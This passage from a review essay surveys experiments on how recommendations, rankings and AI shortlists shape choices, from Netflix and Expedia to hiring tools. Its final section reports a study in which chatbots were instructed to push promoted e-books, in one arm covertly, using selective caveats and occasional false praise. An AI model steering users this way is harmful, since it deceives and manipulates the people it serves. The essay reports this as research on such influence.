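### Whether viewers are better off

Zielnicki and colleagues decline to estimate what the recommendations are worth to users. Their bonus combines everything that makes people more likely to watch a recommended title, and those causes could affect viewers differently. Someone who saved ten minutes of searching would look the same in the data as someone who settled for the first thing on the page and missed something better.

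The 60-day experiment offers some indirect evidence. Subscribers who received the updates finished more titles, or at least watched a good part of them. They also gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but positive ratings fell slightly as a share of the titles they played. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to play a few extra titles that they liked less than their usual choices. Nearly all the researchers on both studies worked at Netflix, and outsiders can't examine the data.

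### Making people aware or informing them

The signs on Tokyo's drinks machines seemed to make people want a drink more as well as notice it. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that Netflix's recommendations work mainly by informing people about titles, rather than by making them aware that the titles exist. They take this assumption from an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. A version of their model in which recommendations affect only awareness fitted the data less well.

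For each user, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, took the 750 unseen films that MovieLens predicted the user would like most. They went down the list three films at a time, randomly assigning one to a control group, one to an exposure group and one to a recommendation group. For about six months, the site recommended only films from the recommendation group. Surveys also asked users how much they expected to like films from the exposure and recommendation groups. The surveys showed each film's title and poster but not the site's prediction, so they could make users aware of a film without recommending it.

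The study covered 1,006 users. MovieLens can't observe what people watch, so the researchers used two measures of viewing. One counted any film that a user rated during the study. The stricter one also required that the user had earlier marked the film as unseen or gave a date for watching it. The table covers only groups of three in which the site surveyed or recommended at least one film.

| Share of films watched | Stricter measure | Any rating |
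|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

By the stricter measure, exposure added 0.2 percentage points and recommending added another 1.8, so awareness accounted for a tenth of the increase, compared with almost half by the other measure. The stricter measure is more believable because the survey asked people whether they had seen each film and invited them to rate it if they had, so some of the extra ratings in the exposure group were probably for films they had watched years before.

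Even the stricter figures may understate how much awareness matters. Users saw a surveyed film briefly, in a list of ten, while a recommended film appeared in the top row of the home page, where they could click on it, and might appear again on later visits. This more prominent and repeated exposure could account for some of the additional 1.8 points without changing what people expected of the film.

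The surveys give more direct evidence about expectations. On average, recommending a film did not make users any more certain whether they would like it. It did so only for films they had been very unsure about, and their expectations of those films also moved towards the site's prediction. Recommending a film also raised the chance that a user would open its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while the survey had no such effect. A user who reads the synopsis and watches the trailer before deciding is still exercising judgment, but the site has influenced which films they look into.

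Later research on MovieLens raises doubts about how much users could learn from the site's recommendations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared 551 guesses that members made about unseen films with the ratings they later gave. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions. Among each member's 100 top-ranked films, the site put pairs in the right order only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Seeing a film in the top row therefore gave users little information about whether they would prefer it to the others in that group. If it still raised their expectations, some of the effect may have been persuasion rather than useful information.

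These guesses are a small and unusual sample, because members later rated only about 2% of the films they had made guesses about, and people tend to watch films they already expect to like. The site's predictions may have been more helpful for films that members knew less about. In the 2026 version of the MovieLens study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues), information had the strongest effect on less experienced users. If the same is true on Netflix, a model with one bonus for everybody will understate the recommender's influence on newcomers and overstate its influence on people who already know what they want to watch.

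## Hotel search results in random order

Netflix's recommender puts titles people are likely to want high on the page, so a title's position and its appeal go together. Likewise, if the first hotel on a travel site gets the most bookings, travellers may choose it because it comes first or because it is the best. When hotels are listed in random order, a good hotel is as likely to appear 25th as first, so any average advantage of first place must come from the position itself.

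The travel site Expedia showed hotels in random order to some of its customers and released the records for a competition to improve its ranking. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, used them to measure the effect of a hotel's position. The data cover 166,036 searches from November 2012 to June 2013, about 31% of which listed hotels in random order. Searches returned an average of 27 hotels on the first page. In the online appendix, Ursu checked that the randomization had worked. The share of searches with a random order stayed the same throughout the day, and the hotels' average price, star rating and review score hardly varied with their position in the random lists.

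### Clicks and bookings

Expedia's customers had to click through to a hotel's page before booking it, so the records separate looking at a hotel from choosing it. In the dissertation that became the article, Ursu (2016) compared hotels in different parts of the random lists with those in 21st place or lower, after adjusting for price, star rating and other features.

| Place in the random list | Extra chance of a click | Extra chance of a booking after a click |
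|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 6.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 6–10 | 2.7 points | −0.1 points |
| 11–15 | 1.4 points | −0.1 points |
| 16–20 | 0.8 points | −0.2 points |

The differences in clicks are large compared with the average click rate of about 4% for hotels in these lists. None of the differences in bookings after a click is statistically significant. About 6.7% of clicks led to a booking, and the margin of error for the top five places is roughly half a percentage point, so the data are consistent with at most a small effect.

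In Expedia's own ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. The random lists suggest that bookings per click were higher there because Expedia had put better hotels at the top. Without those lists, someone might have concluded that a high place makes people more willing to book a hotel they have already examined. Ursu compares only the direction of these results, because Expedia's sample from its own ranking included a much larger share of searches that ended in a booking than its sample of random lists did.

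Randomization doesn't fully protect the comparison of bookings after a click, because travellers choose what to click. Someone who scrolls down to the 25th hotel and opens its page may be keener on it than someone who opens the first. If a top position makes people more likely to book, this difference in keenness could offset the effect and produce the same booking rate after a click at every position. The appendix contains a hint of such differences. The first hotel's odds of getting a click were about 30% higher than the second's, but its odds of getting a booking were no higher. Perhaps some people clicked on the first hotel out of curiosity, but Expedia sometimes put advertisements in that position, which may also have affected the result.

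Measuring bookings as a share of all searches avoids this difficulty. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, did this with the same random lists. Moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.8 percentage points, or 40% of the average, and its chance of a booking by 0.10 points, or 38% of the average. Clicks and bookings rose by nearly the same proportion, as they would if position affected only which hotels people looked at.

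Some hotels gained much more than others from a higher position in the search results. Greminger found that cheap hotels gained more clicks and bookings than expensive ones, and that hotels with more appealing features also tended to gain more. The Netflix model produced a similar pattern for likely viewers, but largely because of its assumptions. Greminger's estimates allowed the effect of position to vary with a hotel's features, so the opposite result was possible.

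### When each click costs effort

Ursu explains the results with a sequential-search model, in which a traveller opens one hotel's page at a time and decides after each whether to continue. The list shows part of what a hotel is worth to the traveller, v, and its page reveals the rest, ε, so its full value is u = v + ε. Opening the page costs time and effort. The cost depends on the hotel's position:

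c = exp(k + δ · position),

where k sets the general level of the cost and δ determines how quickly it rises further down the list.

The model gives each unopened hotel a score, z, called its reservation value. This is the value of a sure alternative that would make opening the page only just worth the effort:

c = E[max(u − z, 0)].

The right side is the average gain from finding something better than z. A higher cost therefore lowers z, and a more promising hotel has a higher one. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 that the best strategy has three rules:

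1. Open the unopened hotel with the highest z.
2. Stop when the best option found so far is worth more than every remaining z.
3. Choose the best option found, which may be to book nothing.

Position affects the first two rules, through the effort a click takes, but not the third. In an invented example, two hotels both look worth $100 on the list. Each hotel's page reveals that it is really worth either $120 or $80, with equal probability. Booking neither is worth $90 to the traveller. Opening the first hotel's page takes $2 worth of effort and opening the second's takes $6 worth, which gives z values of $116 and $108. The traveller opens the first hotel's page and books that hotel if it is worth $120. Otherwise she opens the second's page and books that hotel if it is worth $120.

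| | When listed first | When listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she opens the hotel's page | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that she books it | 50% | 25% |
| Chance that she books it after opening the page | 50% | 50% |

Swapping the two hotels doubles the bookings of the one moved to first place and halves the other's, while the booking rate after a click stays at 50%. The order changes her choice only when both hotels are worth $120, because she then books whichever comes first and never opens the other. This happens a quarter of the time, so the site determines 25% of her choices (the changed-choice share), even though she never makes a mistake in comparing the hotels she has opened.

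Greminger's averages allow a rough calculation for the real lists. Reversing a list of 26 hotels moves the last one up 25 places, the one above it up 23, and so on, for a total of 169 places. Each place a hotel moves up adds about 0.008 percentage points to its chance of being booked, so at least 1.35 searches in every 100 would end differently. Only about eight in 100 ended in a booking, so the changed outcomes would equal at least a sixth of the number of bookings. This assumes that each place matters equally, but the click data suggest that the top few matter most.

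A list can therefore have considerable influence on which options people examine, even if they make the final comparison themselves. But many people examine too few options to compare much. In 93% of the Expedia searches, the traveller clicked on only one hotel, and so could compare its full details only with booking nothing or with what the list showed about the other hotels.

Ursu estimates that each place further down the list added an average of $1.92 to the cost of a click. Earlier estimates, made without randomly ordered results, were as high as $35. The model's estimates of the total cost of a click are less reliable, partly because the data don't link repeated searches by the same person. On another travel site, combining each person's searches reduced the estimated cost from about $71 to $30.

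### Effort or trust

People might also click on the first hotel because they expect a travel site to put the best ones at the top, and Expedia didn't tell its customers that the order was random. Ursu tried to rule out this explanation using advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels, which usually appeared in fifth place. These pushed the hotel that would have been fifth down to sixth without changing its rank among the hotels. Its click rate was about two percentage points lower in sixth place, which Ursu attributes to the extra effort. This is fairly weak evidence, because 98.8% of searches had these advertisements and the comparison depends on the few that didn't. Some travellers may also have clicked on the advertisement instead.

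Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, tested the two explanations in an online experiment with 961 people. Participants repeatedly chose one of ten products and earned points according to its value. They could see part of the value on the list and had to give up a point to reveal the rest. One group knew the order was random, a second saw random orders without being told, and a third saw lists that generally put the products with the best hidden values first.

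Participants who knew the order was random still clicked more often near the top, so expectations can't explain the whole effect. For them, moving a product down one place reduced clicks as much as lowering its visible value by 0.3 points. In the group with the helpful order, the figure was 0.55 points, and these participants learned over time to start with better products. People therefore respond more strongly to position when they have learned from experience to trust the ranking.

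In a second study, Fong and colleagues switched from a helpful order to a random one without telling participants, who kept trusting the ranking for several rounds before they adjusted. Researchers who run a short experiment on a real site can therefore mistake trust for a wish to save effort. The difference matters if a platform starts promoting worse products, because people who click near the top out of trust can learn to look elsewhere, while those who do it to save effort will continue. Fong and colleagues simulated a platform that moved the two worst products to the top. A model that attributed the whole position effect to saving effort predicted that shoppers would lose 3.3% of their surplus, compared with 0.84% for a model that allowed them to learn.

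The experiment also supports Ursu's view that people make the final comparison independently. Participants who opened at least two products chose the best of them 93% of the time. However, they only had to add up points, which is easier than comparing hotels.

Greminger proposes a different mechanism, in which people don't know what is further down the list until they scroll to it. Ursu's model assumes that travellers see the whole list without effort and that only opening a page takes effort, so an outstanding hotel can attract a click even from the bottom. In Greminger's model, many travellers never scroll far enough to see that hotel. This helps explain why appealing hotels gain so much from a higher place, and Greminger reports that the model fits the effects of position on bookings better. The Expedia data don't record scrolling, so we can't observe directly which hotels people saw.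 If Greminger is right, a low place often keeps a hotel out of the consideration set.

### Poor lists and missing hotels

Random order can also change how people use a list. A traveller who finds unsuitable hotels at the top may scroll further than usual, trust the site less or leave. Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the data exclude people who left without clicking. There could be many of them, since only 23% of searches on the other travel site led to a click. The effect of position on a list that people trust could therefore be larger than the effect measured on random lists.

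The experiment also measures only the effect of moving hotels within the list. A hotel in the middle had about a 0.27% chance of being booked. Moving it to the top would add about 0.10 percentage points, but removing it from the list would eliminate the full 0.27%, except for bookings by travellers who looked for it by name. Measuring the effect of exclusion requires an experiment that randomly changes which options people see.

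### When a longer list reduces purchases

The number of options on a list can also affect whether people choose anything. Long, Sun and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 1.6 million shoppers, reported in *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (2025). UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes the design. For two months in 2020, the Chinese retailer Alibaba sent an automatic message to customers who had asked a seller about a product but hadn't bought it within five minutes. The researchers varied the number of products in the message from one to four. The product the customer had asked about always came first, and an algorithm chose the others.

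Shoppers were most likely to buy something from the message when it contained two products, and purchases fell when it contained three or four. Long and colleagues attribute up to 64% of this fall to fewer people clicking on any product, which means much of the effect again came before shoppers had examined the options. The fall was larger for expensive products and on working days, and smaller for clothing.

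The sequential-search model can't explain this result without a further assumption. In the model, adding a product to the end of a list doesn't change the reservation values of the earlier ones, so it can't make anyone less likely to open a page. The researchers suggest that shoppers with more options worry more about choosing the wrong one and put off the decision. The extra products may also have been less suitable, which could have made the whole message look less useful.

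Long and colleagues counted only purchases of products in the message, so some shoppers who ignored a longer list may have bought something else. A seller who looked only at which recommended products people bought would miss this part of the list's influence, because shoppers who choose none of them don't appear in those sales.

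## Hiring shortlists: experiments that change who or what recommends candidates

An AI can influence a hiring decision by recommending some of the applicants a manager is looking at, or by determining which applicants the manager sees. Hiring experiments have tested these two influences separately, which is hard to do on a hotel site because a low rank makes a hotel less noticeable and may also keep travellers from scrolling to it.

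### Choosing three of five résumés

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested the effect of recommendations alone. They asked 528 people online to screen applicants for 16 occupations, ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each trial, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White, two belonged to another group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers used those a separate panel had rated most similar in quality. They indicated race through names and membership in student and cultural organizations.

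Each participant did this four times, the first time without AI. In the other three trials, shown in random order, the screen showed which applicants an AI supposedly recommended. The neutral version recommended one White applicant and one from the other group. The severely biased version recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The moderately biased version favoured one group about as often as three real language models had favoured White applicants when ranking résumés for the researchers. For high-status jobs, each participant's two biased versions favoured the same group, chosen at random.

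Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers recorded which group got the majority. These are their estimates for high-status jobs:

| AI recommendations | Share of trials with a White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 90.4% |
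| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25.0% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 9.3% |

Under severe bias, the favoured group therefore got the majority about 90% of the time. For low-status jobs the figure was about 85%.

The 90% is the share of trials in which participants chose both recommended applicants, plus one of the others. In the remaining trials they still chose one of the two, because they needed three people and only two qualified applicants lacked a recommendation. The share of recommendations they followed was therefore higher, about 95%. But someone picking three of the four qualified applicants at random would choose 75% of the recommended ones on average, so much of that agreement comes from the rules of the task.

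### Why the bias had to vary

If the AI had favoured only White applicants, a follow rate of 90% could have meant either that participants deferred to it or that they preferred White applicants anyway. The trial without AI suggests that they had no such preference, but that trial always came first, when participants had the least practice.

Reversing the bias at random is a better comparison. The two groups of participants were alike on average and saw equally good résumés, so if they had ignored the AI, they would have chosen a White majority about equally often. Instead, they chose one in 90.4% of shortlists in one group and 9.3% in the other. By the bounds in the first section, reversing a severely biased AI's preference would have changed at least 81% of the shortlists. Compared with neutral recommendations, severe bias towards White applicants changed at least 42%.

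This comparison is much harder without randomization. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied a Danish job portal whose recruiters choose whether to consult AI recommendations. If recruiters consult them mainly when a vacancy is hard to fill, their shortlists with and without AI will differ for reasons unrelated to the AI.

The experiment can detect the AI's influence only when that influence changes the racial balance of the shortlist. Suppose everyone who saw neutral recommendations chose both recommended applicants and tossed a coin for the third. Half the shortlists would have a White majority, the same as if everyone had ignored the AI. The 48.8% in the neutral condition is therefore not evidence that an unbiased AI has no effect on people's choices. Testing this would require randomizing which individual the AI recommended within each group and comparing how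 often people chose that person with and without the recommendation.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably predict how much it influenced them. Among those who later called the recommendations poor, severe bias against White applicants for high-status jobs still made participants 44.6% less likely to choose a majority of White applicants than with no AI. People who said the recommendations weren't important to them hardly changed their choices when the AI severely favoured White applicants for those jobs, but changed them as much as other participants did when it favoured the other group. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these people resisted the bias only when it matched a familiar stereotype and was therefore easy to spot. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming.

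### Equal candidates, little time and online participants

The experiment's main limitation is that the qualified applicants were about equally good. Participants who couldn't tell them apart lost nothing by following the AI's recommendation, so recommendations probably had more influence than they would if one applicant were clearly better. The AI also never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the study doesn't show how often people would accept an obviously bad recommendation.

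The researchers dropped the 15% of trials in which someone chose the unqualified applicant. This removes inattentive participants, but if the recommendations affected who made that mistake, the remaining trials are no longer a perfectly random comparison.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to get. The simulated AI gave no reasons for its recommendations. A chatbot usually would, and its reasons could make a recommendation more persuasive or give a careful reader something to check. To resemble real screening, the researchers set a time limit that allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé. With more time, people might rely on the AI less.

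The participants were members of the public, and most had little hiring experience. Experience made no detectable difference to their choices, but studying professionals is a better test. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told them how accurate it was.

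Recruiters followed the more accurate AIs more often. Any AI improved their decisions on average, but recruiters with the 75% accurate AI made better decisions and spent longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate one. The difference in performance was statistically clear only on a scale that accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, so it is less certain than the difference in how closely they followed the AI.

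Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which checking takes effort. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking always gives the right answer but takes effort worth 0.2. With the 75%-accurate AI, following it unchecked is worth 0.75 and checking is worth 0.80, so she checks and is always right. With the 85%-accurate AI, following it is worth 0.85, so she stops checking and is wrong 15% of the time. Both choices are sensible, like that of Aghion and Tirole's boss, who investigates less when she expects to agree with the subordinate. A high follow rate among professionals may therefore reflect a reasonable judgment about the AI's accuracy, although those who don't check can't catch its mistakes.

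An AI's influence can also offset a human bias. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) asked professional assessors to rate applicants for a web developer job and randomized whether they saw scores from an AI recruitment tool. Without the scores, assessors rated women substantially lower than men when they saw applicants' names, but rated them equally when they didn't. The gap closed when assessors saw the AI's scores along with the names.

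### Changing who reaches the interview

A field trial by Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested the other kind of influence. (The child-protection study with a similar title is unrelated.) About 37,000 people applied for a junior software job at micro1, a company that sells an AI interviewer. The researchers randomly assigned 70% of them to an AI interview and the rest to ordinary screening, in which recruiters chose finalists from résumés. The AI interviewed applicants by video, set a short coding task and rated their skills. Recruiters then used its reports to choose finalists.

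| | AI interview | Résumé screening |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | about 26,000 | about 11,000 |
| Completed the AI interview | 5,560 | – |
| Met the AI interview's pass criteria | 286 | – |
| Chosen by recruiters for the final interview | 35 | 35 |
| Passed the final interview | 19 (54%) | 12 (34%) |

The 20-point difference comes from seven people and has a standard error of 12 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 3-point disadvantage to a 43-point advantage. Adjusting for the finalists' age, education and other characteristics raised the estimate to 26 points, which is barely statistically significant.

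Five months later, finalists from the AI group were 17 percentage points more likely to list a new job on their LinkedIn profiles, with a standard error of 8. This measure doesn't depend on the opinion of micro1's interviewers, although two of the study's four authors had positions at the company.

The final interviewers weren't the recruiters who had picked the finalists, and they didn't know which finalists had come through the AI interview, so they had no AI recommendation to follow or reject. The difference in pass rates therefore measures the quality of the pool that the AI helped to form, not deference to the AI.

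These interviewers could judge the 35 finalists from the AI group on their merits, and they turned down 16 of them. But the pass criteria had already eliminated more than 5,000 people who had completed the AI interview. Anyone the AI had wrongly rated as a beginner would never have met an interviewer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the interviewers had both formal and real authority over which finalists passed, but no authority over who became a finalist.

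Even if the pass rates had been equal, with 12 of 35 finalists passing in each group, the AI might still have led to completely different people getting through. The trial can't show how far the two methods' lists would have overlapped, because each applicant went through only one process. But the company also calculated résumé scores for the AI group, without showing them to recruiters, and the researchers compared how the two systems ranked the same people. The third of applicants who gained most from the AI's ranking had an average résumé score of 72 out of 100, compared with 98 for the third who lost most. Some gap is inevitable, since only people with low résumé rankings can rise far, but one this large suggests that the two methods would have produced very different lists.

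The AI also can't be credited with every difference between the two pools. Only 24% of the people invited to the AI interview completed it, and those who didn't were less likely to have found a new job five months later. The interview took around 40 minutes, so it may have selected people who were keen to find work before the AI rated anybody. A human interview of the same length might have done this too. The format can also deter many applicants. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with over 3,000 people in which asking applicants to record answers without an interviewer present cut the share who continued by more than half.

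The recruiters who chose the finalists saw the AI's reports and may have deferred to them, but the trial had no group of recruiters choosing from the same 286 people without the reports. The baseline, résumé screening, also used an algorithm, which scored applicants by keywords. The trial therefore can't show how either group's finalists would compare with those chosen by recruiters without automated help.

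### When the AI gathers the information

An AI can affect hiring without recommending or rejecting anyone. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers.

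The applicants in each group were alike on average and the AI gave no verdict on them, so the extra offers must come from how the interviews went or what recruiters learned from them. The AI changed the decisions of recruiters who had full authority to make them, yet this system has no override rate because it makes no recommendations.

Similar influence may go unnoticed in ordinary recruiting. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who had used generative AI in hiring. The interviews took place between September and December 2025. Most recruiters were sure that they made the decisions, but many used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and the rubrics for scoring answers, and to summarize what applicants had said. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" because it shaped what recruiters looked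 for and what they knew, often before they thought of themselves as making a decision.

One recruitment director said his company didn't use AI for any real decisions. He also described how Google's Gemini transcribed his conversations with hiring managers, extracted the main themes, and turned them into interview questions and scoring rubrics that needed little further work. Another recruiter gave the hiring manager an AI summary of each interview. The full transcript was available, but he said people very rarely checked it. A third recruiter said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and had given the agent its instructions.

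She is responsible for the decision, but her authority is closer to formal than real. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, argues that having a human in the loop is weak evidence of control unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. The recruiters in these interviews generally had the authority. Someone who reads only an AI's summary may lack the information, because they can't tell whether the summary left out a strong answer or the applicant never gave one.

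### What an experiment on the shortlist misses

Suppose an employer randomizes whether managers see an AI's recommended candidate, but uses AI-written criteria for every vacancy. Managers who don't see the recommendation may still choose the same person, because they are scoring applicants by the criteria that the AI drew up. In this invented example, the figures show how many managers in every 100 hire the AI's preferred candidate:

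| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Manager writes the criteria | 40 | 65 |
| AI writes the criteria | 75 | 80 |

In the employer's experiment, which covers only the bottom row, the recommendation adds 5 hires per 100. The recommendation and criteria together add 40 compared with a process that uses no AI. The experiment correctly measures the effect of showing the recommendation, but its baseline already includes most of the AI's influence.

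Measuring the rest requires randomizing earlier in the process. An employer could randomly assign whole vacancies to human-written or AI-written criteria before anyone reads an application, then show or hide the recommendation within each group. This would fill in all four cells of the table. To test the effect of summaries, the employer could give some managers the AI's summary and others the full transcript. Wilson and colleagues wrote the job descriptions themselves and showed everyone complete résumés, so their experiment doesn't measure these other forms of influence.

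The interviews identify ways AI might shape decisions but can't show how much it does. The director might have written much the same rubric without Gemini, and a careful summary might lead a manager to the same decision as the transcript. The sample was also small and selective. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three people found through personal contacts and referrals. Participants described their work from memory, and some left out details because of company policy.

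### Hiding recommendations from real employers

Researchers are running experiments in which real employers see recommendations only some of the time. A project by Barbareschi, Miserocchi and others was presented in January 2026 at LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg. It uses more than 250,000 applications from Restworld, an Italian platform that matches workers with restaurants and hotels. Restworld moved in stages from shortlists drawn up by people to ones drawn up partly or wholly by AI.

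The change increased interview and hiring rates for both Italians and migrants. It also made the shortlists considerably longer, so the increases may come from listing more people rather than from choosing them differently. A study would have to compare human and AI lists of the same length to separate these two explanations.

The project's further experiments randomize whether employers can see the algorithm's recommendations. The group does not appear to have published results as of early December 2026. How to interpret the results will depend on what employers see when the recommendations are hidden. If the AI still picks the shortlist and the experiment removes only the label saying so, it will measure deference to the label, as Wilson and colleagues did. If employers see all the applicants, or a list drawn up by a person, it will also measure the effect of leaving applicants off the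 shortlist.

Recommendations can also affect whether an employer hires anyone at all. Horton's *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (2017) reports that employers in an online labour market filled 20% more of their technical vacancies when an algorithm recommended workers to them, with no evidence that they hired fewer of the workers it didn't recommend. The recommendations therefore seem mainly to have filled vacancies that would otherwise have stayed empty.

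Two other trials place the AI earlier in the process. J-PAL's *Recommender System in the Labor-Market* describes a large randomized evaluation in France, where AI suggests candidates to public employment service caseworkers looking for people to fill employers' vacancies. An employer who receives only a caseworker's list sees no AI recommendation to override, even if the AI supplied most of the names.

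The other trial, registered as *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026), will randomly assign 1,304 applicants to AI-assisted or human evaluation of their CVs and follow the performance of those hired for up to a year. It is due to finish in December 2027. Because it randomizes applicants rather than vacancies, it could overstate the AI's effect if the two groups compete for the same interviews. Suppose each group has 100 applicants and there are 20 interview places, which would normally split evenly. If AI evaluation moves two places from one group to the other, the groups end up with 12 and 8, a difference of four places even though only two moved.

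## Shopping chatbots with randomly promoted books

Hiding an AI's recommendations from some employers shows what those recommendations add. Researchers can also keep the AI in place, add or promote options that are random or known to be wrong, and count how often people choose them. This method is called counterfactual option insertion. The study that planted errors in ChatGPT's medical advice used wrong options to test whether people check what they read. Shopping rarely has a wrong answer, so random options suit it better.

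In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used random options in an experiment with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each reader browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced between about $3 and $10, and picked one to receive after the study. Some readers used a search box, and the others used a chatbot that ran on one of three American language models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) or two Chinese ones (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

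### Why random promotion supplies a baseline

For each request, software found the closest matches in the catalogue and randomly marked a fifth of them for promotion. Each page of search results listed ten books, with the two promoted books at the top. The chatbot showed five books at a time, with the promoted one first.

Suppose a reader asks for wartime fiction and would pick a submarine novel if the site promoted nothing. Because the promoted books are chosen at random, that novel has a one-in-five chance of being promoted, however well it suits him. If promotion has no effect, about 20% of readers will choose a promoted book, however carefully they choose. An online shop's ordinary sales don't provide this baseline, because sellers tend to promote products they expect people to want.

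The study had five arms of about 400 readers each:

| Arm | What happened to the promoted books | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Top of each page of results | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | First in the chatbot's list, with the catalogue's own description | 26.8% |
| Active persuasion | First in the list, and the model had instructions to push them | 61.2% |
| Labelled persuasion | As in active persuasion, plus a warning to readers and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
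| Concealed persuasion | As in active persuasion, but the model had instructions to avoid detection | 40.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so the result for search placement is compatible with no effect. The other four results are clearly above 20%. The five language models did not differ significantly within any arm.

If promotion had no effect, 80% of readers would have picked an unpromoted book. Active persuasion raised the promoted share by 41.2 points, so it must have changed the choices of at least half of those readers. The same calculation gives minimums of about 3% for search placement and 8.5% for chat placement.

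### Wording against placement

Comparing active persuasion with chat placement gives the cleanest measure of the effect of wording, because readers in both arms used the same chatbot and saw the promoted book first. In the persuasion arm, the chatbot also generated arguments for promoted books, and readers chose them 34.4 percentage points more often. Replacing the search box with a chatbot that only put promoted books first raised their share by 4.4 points, a difference that chance could explain.

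Placement may still have an effect. When Expedia listed hotels in random order, moving one from the middle to the top raised its bookings by 38%. A similar gain would take the 20% here to about 28%, close to the result for chat placement.

One other difference between the chatbot arms was that readers in the placement arm saw the catalogue's descriptions, whereas the persuading models wrote their own for all five books. If the models had described every book equally favourably, the promoted one would have gained no advantage, so the increase must come from the models treating the books differently.

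Salvi and colleagues classified the sales tactics in each description. In the active persuasion arm, the models were 96 percentage points more likely to use superlatives and emotional language for promoted books than for other books. They were also 65 points more likely to connect promoted books to the reader's stated tastes. Outright false praise was rare, and was 3 points more common for promoted books.

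The models also described unpromoted books less favorably. They attached caveats or warnings to these books 55 percentage points more often than to promoted ones, and gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 percentage points more often. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a promoted book than about an unpromoted one.

These tactics predicted the outcome better than praise did. Conversations with more caveats about the unpromoted books were the most likely to end in a promoted choice, followed by those with more perfunctory descriptions. Superlatives did not predict the choice, probably because nearly every promoted book got them. However, the models chose their own tactics in each conversation and may have used more caveats with readers who already seemed easy to steer. Showing that caveats cause the switch would require randomly assigning the tactics too.

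If the caveats do work, they leave all five books on the screen but shrink the consideration set, perhaps to a single title.

Concealment made the models less effective. They had instructions to keep the descriptions similar in length, and they used fewer caveats and personal appeals. The promoted share fell by 20.5 points but was still 13.8 points above chat placement.

The label made less difference. The promoted share was 5.7 points lower with the label and warning than without them, but the margin of error runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. The study therefore gives no good evidence that labels work, but it doesn't rule out that they help noticeably. Salvi and colleagues ran the first three arms in January 2026 and the labelled and concealed arms in February, so they did not randomly divide readers between the two months. They recruited both groups in the same way, so a large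 difference between the groups is unlikely.

### How many readers would switch

The bounds from the first section give a range for how many readers would switch between promoted and unpromoted titles. The promoted share rose from 22.4% under search placement to 61.2% under active persuasion, so at least 38.8% of readers would switch. The unpromoted shares were 77.6% and 38.8%, which add up to 116.4%, so at least 16.4% of readers would choose an unpromoted book under both conditions, and at most 83.6% would switch.

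The lower figure is right if persuasion never turns anyone away from a promoted book. Some readers surely dislike being pressured, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. The range also leaves out readers who would switch from one unpromoted book to another, perhaps because the model advised them against the first, so the full share of changed choices could exceed 83.6%.

This comparison changes the interface as well as the wording. Search returned up to 50 books that readers could page through, whereas the chatbot offered five at a time and answered questions about them. With chat placement as the baseline, only the wording changes, and the range becomes 34.4% to 88.0%. The first range is relevant to a shop considering replacing its search box with a persuasive chatbot, and the second is relevant to a company deciding whether to make its existing chatbot persuasive.

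### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

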